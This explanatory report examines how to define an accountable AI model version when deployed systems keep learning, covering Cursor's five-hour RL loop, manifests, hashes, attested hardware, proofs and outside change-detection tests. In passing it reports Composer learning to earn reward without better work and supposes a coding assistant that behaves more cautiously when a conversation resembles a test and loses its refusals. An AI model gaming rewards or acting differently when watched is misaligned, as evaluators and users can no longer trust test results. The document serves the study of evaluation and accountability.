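# Defining an accountable model version when AI systems learn continuously in deployment

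## How AI systems change after they have been evaluated

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems before release to learn, for example, whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon or whether a coding assistant writes insecure code. Each evaluation describes the system as it was when tested. After release, the system may keep changing under the same name. Its developer may retrain it on what users do, it may store notes about its users, and someone may edit the instructions or documents it works from. As these changes accumulate, it becomes hard to tell what the evaluation still covers and who is responsible for the changes. Defining an accountable version means deciding which state of the system counts as the tested one, how much the system may change before the evaluation no longer applies, and who is responsible for it in the meantime.

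Drug makers have had to solve a similar problem in continuous manufacturing, where powder enters one end of a production line and tablets leave the other with no natural break between batches. The maker must still say which tablets a test covers and which to recall. Each part of the definition can be compared with their methods, though AI systems change in ways that tablets do not.

### The parts that can change

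Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article from early 2026, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

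A product combines the checkpoint with other parts. The system prompt is standing text from the developer that the model receives before the user's words, and it may set the model's tone or rule out certain subjects. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the software searches for relevant passages, which it copies to the model along with the question. Memory consists of notes that the software saves from conversations and supplies in later ones. All of this text reaches the model through its context window, the text it can take in at once. The surrounding software, often called a harness, runs the model and gives it tools such as a file editor. These parts, together with the weights and the settings, make up the system's configuration, which is everything that can materially affect its behaviour at a given moment.

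A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually looked the name up in its memory. Its weights are the same as they were before the user's first conversation with it.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual process for releasing an AI system. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen model and deploys it. User feedback may inform a successor, but the developer trains that successor separately and tests it before release. An evaluator's report on the model therefore also describes the product, because the developer deploys the same model that was evaluated.

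*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, formalizes the same point. Let z(s,t) be a system's internal state after turn t of session s, which can include weights, memories, and earlier inputs and outputs. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from the distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, z(0,0), so the distribution depends only on x and is the same for every user on any date. Once the state changes, a test made at z(0,0) is direct evidence only about the system in that state, and applying the result to today's system requires a further argument.

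Freezing a model keeps it the same between testing and deployment, but the evaluation is still incomplete. Evaluators can try only a small sample of possible inputs, and a frozen model may still surprise them on the rest. Outsiders also have to rely largely on trust that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Barez notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their deployed models.

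### Four levels of change

Continual learning means lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour caused by its use, whether the change is stored in weights, memory, retrieval stores or prompts. Barez uses the term only for changes to the weights, while Pacchiardi and colleagues use it more broadly and classify systems by where the adaptation is stored. Their scheme has a frozen baseline and three levels of learning. A cooking assistant whose user has a nut allergy can illustrate all of them.

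A **frozen** system handles each request separately. If the user mentions the allergy in one request and asks for a biscuit recipe in the next, the recipe may well contain almonds. Much background use of language models works this way, such as when an email program submits messages one at a time for sorting.

With **in-context** learning, the assistant uses earlier turns in the same conversation, so the recipes leave out nuts only until the user closes the chat. This is the least clear case of lasting change, although a coding agent's session can run long enough for its early turns to shape much of the later work.

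**Storage-based** learning carries the information across sessions. The assistant saves a note about the allergy, and a chat opened a month later begins with that note in the context window. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include in this category retrieval stores, agents that edit their own files, and "agent skills", sets of instructions that an agent can load when a task requires them.

In **parameter-based** learning, the model's weights change. Suppose the developer's training software collects thousands of users' reactions to their recipes and adjusts the model accordingly. The assistant may then suggest nuts less often to everyone, including people who have never mentioned an allergy and have no saved note to inspect or delete.

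Real systems combine these levels. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can also run separately for each user or centrally for all users, which determines how many people a bad update affects. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and new releases by a provider because neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The best-documented case of weights changing through everyday use comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a keypress. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. The method, reinforcement learning (RL), gives each of the model's actions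 a score, called a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In the article's simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

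This method needs examples of the current model's behaviour, and every adjustment to the model makes the existing examples out of date. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users and collect new data before it can take the next step, so speed matters. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The three engineers said that most other providers gave users a new model only in a named release every few months.

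In March 2026 the company announced that it had extended the approach to Composer, a more capable model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, lay out the cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) from these interactions and distil them into rewards.
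3. The training system works out how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the new values.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through its evaluation suites, including one named CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so several checkpoints can ship in a day. By the end of a two-week outside evaluation, the product could be more than sixty checkpoints ahead of the version evaluated.

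Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also report no safety measures, such as how often successive checkpoints refuse a harmful request, though they acknowledge that Composer sometimes learned to earn reward without doing better work.

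Each Composer checkpoint is frozen while it serves users. Cursor still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys the model in the traditional order, but repeats the sequence several times a day. The case belongs with parameter-based learning because users' reactions drive every update and the updates are routine, although one could argue that it is only a very fast series of provider releases, which Pacchiardi and colleagues would exclude. Cursor can conveniently label and test the model at each checkpoint. A system that adjusted its weights after every conversation would have no such checkpoints unless its developer created them.

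Users do not see those labels. Cursor shipped the successive checkpoints behind Auto, a setting that lets the company choose the model. A programmer who noticed worse suggestions could not have told from the name which checkpoint had produced them. The company was also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would mean that two customers could be using different weights at the same time.

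It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announced the next model in May 2026, described new training methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but did not mention real-time RL. Cursor had built both models on the same checkpoint from another developer, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). At the end of November the product was renamed Grok Build but kept the same agent harness, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. In March, by contrast, the weights were changing under a fixed name, so a product's name is a poor guide to whether the system has changed.

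### How common each level is in late 2026

In-context learning is part of every ordinary chatbot and coding agent. Storage-based learning is nearly as widespread. ChatGPT and Claude both offer memory that lasts across sessions, coding agents read and write instruction files, and Transformer reported in early 2026 that everyone used retrieval. Wholly frozen systems are now mostly used by software developers, who send separate requests to a model and save nothing between them.

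Parameter-based learning remains rare. Pacchiardi and colleagues described it in May 2026 as "under research", though Cursor had by then applied it to two commercial products. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new. Another worry is that if a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could teach it to produce racist text, and well-meaning ones might gradually erase its earlier training. Google has published designs intended to reduce forgetting. Titans attaches a small memory module, whose weights update during use, to a frozen core model. A later design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. The model Google built to demonstrate it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Bing Liu,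 a specialist in continual learning at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that the model was probably just forgetting "a little bit less".

The public record suggests that frontier general-purpose models do not yet learn continually at scale. Barez wrote in January 2026 that they had not reached that point and, in his view, were still some way off. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had been more optimistic, predicting a satisfying solution within 2026. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still placed the change in the future. He argued that continual learning will erase the distinction between training and deployment on which safety regulation relies, according to StationLM's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), a summary of one of his episodes.

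As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights update automatically from everyday conversations. One possible exception is Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk's company xAI released as a public beta in February 2026. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Musk asked users for feedback and confirmed weekly upgrades. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and validating the result with A/B tests. Neither is a strong source, and neither establishes that the weights changed, since a company can make a weekly upgrade by editing prompts and tools.

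### An evaluation that outlives its subject

Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain how a model that keeps learning after release would affect safety testing. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It passes and goes on sale. From then on, its weights change slightly whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

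Six months later, CodeBot may have become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers have discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Its refusals may also have weakened over thousands of conversations, without anyone attacking it. People who object to a refusal often have a good reason, such as authorised testing of their own systems, so a model that learns from user satisfaction can learn that it should usually comply when someone objects. CodeBot might also come to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. In each case, as Barez puts it, the evaluation "described a model that no longer exists".

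When a model keeps learning after release, its version name becomes unreliable along with its evaluation. If a developer releases a dated model such as GPT-4-0613, readers can tell which model a report means. Barez asks whether CodeBot becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. If CodeBot causes harm, investigators may be unable to separate the effects of the original training from those of later learning. This matters for liability because legal rules generally base it on a decision that somebody made.

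CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez reports no measured case of a deployed assistant losing its refusals in this way. Cursor's practice doesn't match it exactly either, since Cursor tests every checkpoint before release. However, evidence from ordinary training supports the mechanism. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which developers fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and found misbehaviour in unrelated settings. In another case, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. Training aimed at one trait can change others that no one is monitoring, and a regression test for coding quality may not detect those changes.

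### If most of the learning happens in text

Some observers doubt that weight updates will matter much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", an irresistible puzzle that distracts researchers from a simpler route. He expects developers to get something indistinguishable from human learning by scaling up existing systems. According to Transformer, even Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro can already hold roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels, in its context window.

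Dwarkesh Patel complained that a model began to offer good suggestions for his writing only after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, and that it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Patel could collect examples of such rewrites and put them into the context window at the start. On this view, saved examples, skill files and long contexts will supply most of what people want from continual learning, and developers do not need to update the weights.

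Storing what a system learns outside its weights may work for many tasks, and it would make mistakes easier to repair. Barez points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a retrieval store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Even so, the product could still change after its evaluation. In the formula of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the system's answers depend on its whole state z, which includes memories and earlier inputs as well as weights. They note that long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards enough for users to get around them, even though the weights stay the same.

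Patel saw a milder example with the coding agent Claude Code. After he used a command that compresses the conversation so far, the agent would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together. The compression had dropped the reason for the optimisation. The configuration and the behaviour had changed, although the checkpoint was the same.

Learning through text may create more versions than updating the weights does. Cursor's loop produces a single sequence of checkpoints, which many users share. If a million people use one frozen checkpoint and each has a separate memory, a million configurations are running at once, and each can change whenever its user opens a chat. An evaluator who tested that checkpoint with an empty memory tested a configuration that few regular users still have. A company whose agents write to a shared skill file faces a different risk, because one edit can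 change the behaviour of every agent that loads the file, even though the model's name and weights have not changed since the test.

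## Identifying the exact system a test result refers to

Researchers who find a security flaw in ordinary software can file it in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, where the entry lists the versions that contain the flaw. Published versions do not change, so an administrator can use the entry to check whether the copy on a server is affected. A safety report on an AI service often gives only a product name, so readers cannot check whether it applies to the version they are using.

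*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that evaluators must identify which system a claim is about before anyone can ask whether the claim still holds.

### What a name refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a reader gets from a name to a system. The identifier, i, is the label in the report, such as gpt-4o. Resolution, r, is the process that leads from the identifier to a particular configuration, called the referent. A hosted system's referent can also depend on circumstances, c, such as the date, the user's region or the account type, so they write the referent as r(i;c). If the provider has retired the model, the identifier may not resolve to anything.

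An identifier i has referential stability over a context C (all European users during 2026, say) if r(i;c), the configuration i refers to at c, is the same for every c in C. The same name can be stable over an afternoon but not over a year. Git, the version control system most programmers use, offers several degrees of stability. It computes a commit hash from the content, so the hash always refers to the same content. A tag such as "release 2.0" normally stays fixed, though someone can move it, and a branch name moves to newer work by design. All three are useful, but a test report should cite the commit hash.

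A claim is bound if its identifier refers to a specific configuration and keeps referring to it throughout the context in which people will use the claim; otherwise, it is unbound. "System X is safe" asserts both that some configuration passed the tests and that X still refers to that configuration for whoever relies on the result. More thorough testing supports only the first assertion. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the evaluators tested, but nobody can recover which system that was. A result on one of Cursor's checkpoints, reported under the name Composer, would have stayed bound for about five hours.

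The second assertion can be false even when no one is being deceptive. Providers adjust filters, try changes on some users first and follow different rules in different countries. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and the model kept the same name throughout. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

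Scientists face the same difficulty, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues call the "versioning problem" in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). They cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% in how well they recognised prime numbers between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now offline, so nobody can repeat the tests on them.

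Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier unstable when it leads to "more than one materially different configuration", but they give no threshold for a material difference, even though their own measurements depend on what counts as one.

### Two months of OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI offers the most detailed identifier that Ristea and Mavroudis could find. Each reply from its older programming interface includes a field called system_fingerprint, which the company says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. They varied only the date, sending the same prompt from one US account in batches of 100, with the same random seed and with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero.

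| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the dated model name with the fewest fingerprints returned 37, although researchers generally treat dated names as fixed snapshots. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. A few hundred test prompts would probably have returned many different fingerprints, so an evaluator could not have cited one as the system tested. OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint field and omits it from its newer interface.

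None of this establishes that the models behaved differently. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and two values might stand for two groups of servers running the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis counted changes in the fingerprint but did not report whether the answers also changed.

Evidence from the previous year suggests that large changes in behaviour were much rarer than changes in the label. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. Each check sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the model's possible first tokens. The study found 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. However, the two studies cover different months, and the earlier one ignored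 small shifts because it counted a change only when the difference between successive days rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. OpenAI's fingerprint is a poor name for a configuration because it changes constantly and nobody outside the company knows which changes matter.

### A manifest, line by line

A better identifier would be a manifest, which lists each part of the configuration with its version number or hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one.

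The cooking assistant from the earlier example might have the following manifest. The entries are invented.

| Part | Sample entry | Whose state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint 41, hash 7c1e…, 8-bit numbers | Shared |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Version 3, hash 09ab… | Shared |
| System prompt | Revision 112, hash e4d0… | Shared |
| Safety filters | Allergy filter 2.1, misuse filter 5.0 | Shared |
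| Tools | Recipe search 2.3, unit converter 1.0 | Shared |
| Retrieval store | Snapshot of 1 December, 48,210 documents, hash b82f… | Shared |
| Inference settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 2,000 tokens | Shared |
| Serving software and hardware | Engine build 880, GPU type A | Shared, but may vary by request |
| Company documents | Canteen menus, hash 51c9… | One organisation |
| Saved memory | 14 notes, hash d3a7… | One user |
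| Conversation so far | 6 turns, hash 20fe… | One user, one session |

The first line includes the number format because providers often store weights in fewer bits to save money, which slightly changes the calculation. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the template, which arranges the prompt, can also change what the model receives. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot separate the language model's contribution from that of hidden prompts, filters and web searches, so an entry for the weights alone would leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

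*Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), distinguishes memory in the weights, in the current context, in external stores, and in records of past events and sessions. Comparing the list with these categories helps show whether it omits any place where the system can store what it learns. The survey also notes that researchers disagree about whether a retrieved document is external or contextual memory. A manifest can record it in both places. The store's snapshot covers everything the system could have retrieved, and the conversation's hash covers the passages it received.

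Listing the entries that all users share separately from those specific to each user keeps the record manageable. If s is the shared release and m is one user's state, that user's configuration is the pair (s, m). A provider with a million such pairs needs only one copy of the shared list, plus a short list for each user. Editing one line of s changes all million configurations, while a note saved by one user changes only that user's configuration.

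Even the shared part can vary. If the provider is comparing two system prompts and runs its service on three types of GPU, it has six shared configurations under one name, and a user may encounter several of them in a day. A few more such choices would produce dozens of combinations, which may partly explain OpenAI's long list of fingerprints.

An evaluator cannot test the system with every user's memory, but a manifest lets them report exactly what they tested: "shared release s passed these tests with an empty memory, and with the following 200 sample memories". If the provider publishes hashes of personal notes, anyone could hash a guess such as "allergic to nuts" and see whether it matches, so the provider should mix a secret random value into each note before hashing it.

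### Three standards of sameness

If any line of the manifest changes, the configuration is, strictly speaking, different. Whether it needs a new evaluation depends on which of at least three possible standards people apply.

- **Identical bits:** every file and setting matches exactly.
- **Indistinguishable behaviour:** a stated set of tests finds no difference between the old system and the new one.
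- **Same approved process:** the developer made both by a procedure that someone has approved, including its limits and checks.

Drug makers treat two tablets as the same product if both came from the approved process and meet the same specification, even though no two tablets match atom for atom. Exact match, shared process and shared specification give different answers about whether an AI system is still the same after common changes.

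| Change | Identical bits? | Indistinguishable behaviour? | Same approved process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected typo in the system prompt | No | Perhaps, depending on the test | Yes, if it covers edits to wording |
| A new document in the retrieval store | No, though the weights match | Yes, unless a test question retrieves it | Yes, if the document passed the checks |
| Different hardware | The files match, the full manifest does not | Not always | Yes, if it covers the new hardware |
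| Weights that learn while the shipped file stays unchanged | The file matches, the weights in use do not | Not on what the model learned | Only if it covers the learning |

Correcting a typo in a system's prompt changes the prompt's hash and may change the result of a sensitive test, though most people would still call it the same system. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model chooses repeatedly from short lists of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, and the frequency of each choice is compared with a stored record. The paper also reports results after minor changes to the same model's setup, such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the maximum answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still matched its record in at least 69% of the audits under every minor change, while GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash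 often failed to match theirs under some of them. Correcting a typo is a smaller edit than adding a prompt, so a system with a corrected typo may well pass. A failure would only mean that the model picks colours or numbers at slightly different rates, which has little to do with other behaviour, such as whether it leaves out the nuts.

A new document poses the opposite problem, because the tests may not detect it. If the search software does not retrieve it for any test question, the model receives the same text as before. A document that wrongly lists almond flour as nut-free could enter the recipe store without changing any test result, and the error might appear only when a user asks for a cake recipe. Here the process standard is more useful, because it can require someone to check each document before the software adds it.

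A model's answers can change when it runs on new hardware, even if all its files are identical. Different chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider. The monitor correctly detected a shift in the outputs, but a customer cannot tell from that alone whether the shift matters for a particular use.

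### Learning inside an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a way to do what the last row of the table describes. Many developers release models compressed to four bits per weight. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so the compression software rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels, which are multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights.

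Suppose three neighbouring levels are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 gets the code for 0.30, and the file does not record where in that interval the original weight lay. Liu and colleagues use the interval to store new knowledge. Training might move the weight from 0.30 to 0.33, but rounding it again with the original scale gives the same code, so anyone can recover the released file bit for bit.

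Their main method, CellFill, calculates the weights in use as

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s·BAᵀ).

Ŵ holds the values in the released file, and M holds each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its interval, less a small safety margin. Training changes only the two small matrices A and B, while s is a fixed number. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1 and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, no training step can push a weight past the edge of its interval. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the released codes take up 12.2 GB, and A and B take up 0.1 to 0.4 GB in a separate file. Deleting that file restores the original model.

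Liu and colleagues taught published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. Rounding the weights returned the released codes in all but two runs. In each of those two, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its rounding interval after six rounds of learning.

The model in use still differs from the release, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the release's validation carries over to it. In one series of updates, the updated model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after the first round. They also took a training run that had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back into its interval. The resulting model matched the released file perfectly but was useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released models in comparable tests.

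An inspector who hashed only the released file would have missed these updates. The manifest needs either a second line for the update file or a hash of the weights actually loaded. Liu and colleagues propose calling each update a minor version. Updates gradually fill the rounding intervals, and when the developer rounds the weights again to make more room, the released file changes and they call the result a major version. These labels track changes to the file well but are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Issuing a major version lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points across four tests, but most of the decline came from the learning between major versions, which was labelled as minor.

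The process standard could accommodate such a system if the approval covers the learning as well as the file format. Software can check precisely whether each weight stays inside a fixed interval, but the failed run shows that this constraint does not limit the system's behaviour.

Each standard suits a different purpose. Requiring identical bits is best for recording which system the evaluators tested. Behavioural tests can help decide whether an old result still applies, though small differences may add up. Tests may show no difference between Monday's system and Tuesday's, or between Tuesday's and Wednesday's, but an obvious difference between Monday's and Wednesday's. An approved process permits a developer to keep making changes, but it only works if somebody can check that the developer followed it.

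### Hashes and signatures

Hashing is the easiest way to check a model's identity, because a computer only has to read the file once and compare two short strings. The person checking needs the file, so this works for open-weight models that anyone can download. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers who use such models also record where and when they downloaded them, keep a copy if they can, and report the hardware and software they ran them on.

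A developer can also sign the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone who downloads the file can then use the matching public key to confirm that the developer vouched for it and that nobody has altered it since.

A hash is less useful for a closed model that customers reach over the internet. The provider may send a signed receipt naming the hash of the model it used, but as Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next*, the signature comes from the party that customers want to check. The hash is still worth publishing, because a court or regulator that later obtains the provider's files can check whether they match what the provider declared at the time.

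### Attested hardware

Special hardware can supply evidence that does not rest on the provider's word alone. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's owner and the rest of its software. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains how an outsider can check what is running in one:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the code as it loads, called a measurement.
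2. It signs the measurement with a key tied to that machine.
3. The outsider verifies the signature using certificates from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The outsider compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved software.

NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs support this kind of check. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the customer checks one report on the protected virtual machine and another on the GPU, and encryption protects the data travelling between them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from the encrypted link at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a full check took about 1.2 seconds in tests of another system.

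Ristea and Mavroudis say that AI providers do not yet have the key management system that attestation at commercial scale would require. Customers must also trust the chip maker. According to the survey, these environments are meant to withstand software attacks, but not attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

A measurement taken at launch covers only what the computer loaded then, so it does not capture later changes from continual learning. Imamura describes a Linux feature that keeps a protected log of the hash of each file the machine opens after launch. With suitable settings, this log could record a new checkpoint or an edited prompt. But if the training software changed the weights directly in memory, it would not open a file, so the log would not record the change. The provider would have to design the system to measure and record each update itself.

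When the file is secret, an outsider can use a matching hash to confirm that "something with this digest" is running, in Imamura's words, but learns nothing about what it does. Imamura proposes also running an audit program inside the protected environment. The hardware then signs a statement linking the secret file's hash to the audit's findings, so a customer can check that the system in use is the one that was audited.

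Imamura's prototype only ran a security scanner on Python code, but the design could also cover model weights. It would connect a test result to an exact file without revealing the file, which is much of what a bound claim requires. A developer could still run many audits and publish only the favorable ones, so Imamura suggests that customers specify in advance which audits they want to see.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

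A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI provider could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. Customers would not need to trust the provider or the chip maker.

Proving a model's computation has been slow. Song reports that the most efficient earlier system took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove the computation as the model needed to process the prompt. That system also proved a simplified version of the model that used whole numbers, while real services use floating-point arithmetic, which can give different answers.

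FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026) works with the model as the provider runs it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint close to a cryptographic manifest, that covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. After each answer, background software proves that a random sample of the computing steps was correct, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

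Sampling saves work but can miss errors. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default setting, σ is one half and k is 105, which makes the chance about one in 4 × 10³¹. The chance is set this low because a cheating provider could keep producing proofs until one passed. There is no guarantee when the wrong fraction is below the threshold σ, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer at the default setting and still pass. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

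Song considers the default sufficient for the usual ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a smaller model, because these affect most of the computation. It gives less assurance against a small malicious change to a few answers.

The method is also still slow. Proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, although another computer could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song had not yet completed the argument that the software version used in this test keeps everything secret. If a model keeps learning, the provider would need a new commitment each time the weights changed, which might be feasible for a checkpoint every five hours but probably not for an update after every conversation.

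### Testing from the outside

Hashes, attestation and proofs all require the provider's cooperation when the model is closed. Without it, outsiders can ask a service the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. One such method, Model Equality Testing, compares text samples from two services and calculates how likely the difference between the samples would be if both services ran the same system. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, according to *AgentProv* (2026).

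Newer methods cost very little. The choice test by Miao and colleagues needs 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. When they compared each of those models with itself and with 15 possible substitutes, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for every model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At zero temperature, a model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, the top two tokens are so close that tiny rounding errors decide between them, and the first token varies from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every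 time. The researchers find these prompts by trial and error, then send them repeatedly to see whether the output still varies.

One study tracked 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who went by the name in the request would have been relying on tests of the wrong model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each endpoint. The method needs to see the first token a model generates, so it fails where a service hides the model's reasoning. In a broader survey of 131 endpoints, the search found suitable prompts for at most 78%.

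These tests can be almost too sensitive. The methods from both of Chauvin's groups can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, so every new checkpoint of a system like Cursor's would probably trigger them. These methods cannot distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one, or a new model from a new prompt. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot identify the cause of a mismatch either.

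The 2025 method based on token probabilities compares each day's answers with the previous day's, so it might miss a gradual drift if no single day's change is large enough to detect. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues instead compares each new sample with a fixed baseline and accumulates the evidence. In their trials, it detected a switch of model, software or number format at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

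Passing an equality test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the samples it used. A provider that recognises the test questions could also send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some questions so that others can repeat the test, and keeping a second, changing set private. If only the private questions show a change, the provider may have adapted to the test.

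Agents, which act by calling tools, are harder to test in this way. *AgentProv* points out that agent services may return only the chosen action and its details, with little of the free text that most of these methods analyse. Saved memories are even harder to test. A tester who signs in with a new account gets the shared release and an empty memory, so they can discover that the provider has changed the model for everyone, but not that another user's assistant has lost its note about nuts.

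## Dividing continuous change into lots

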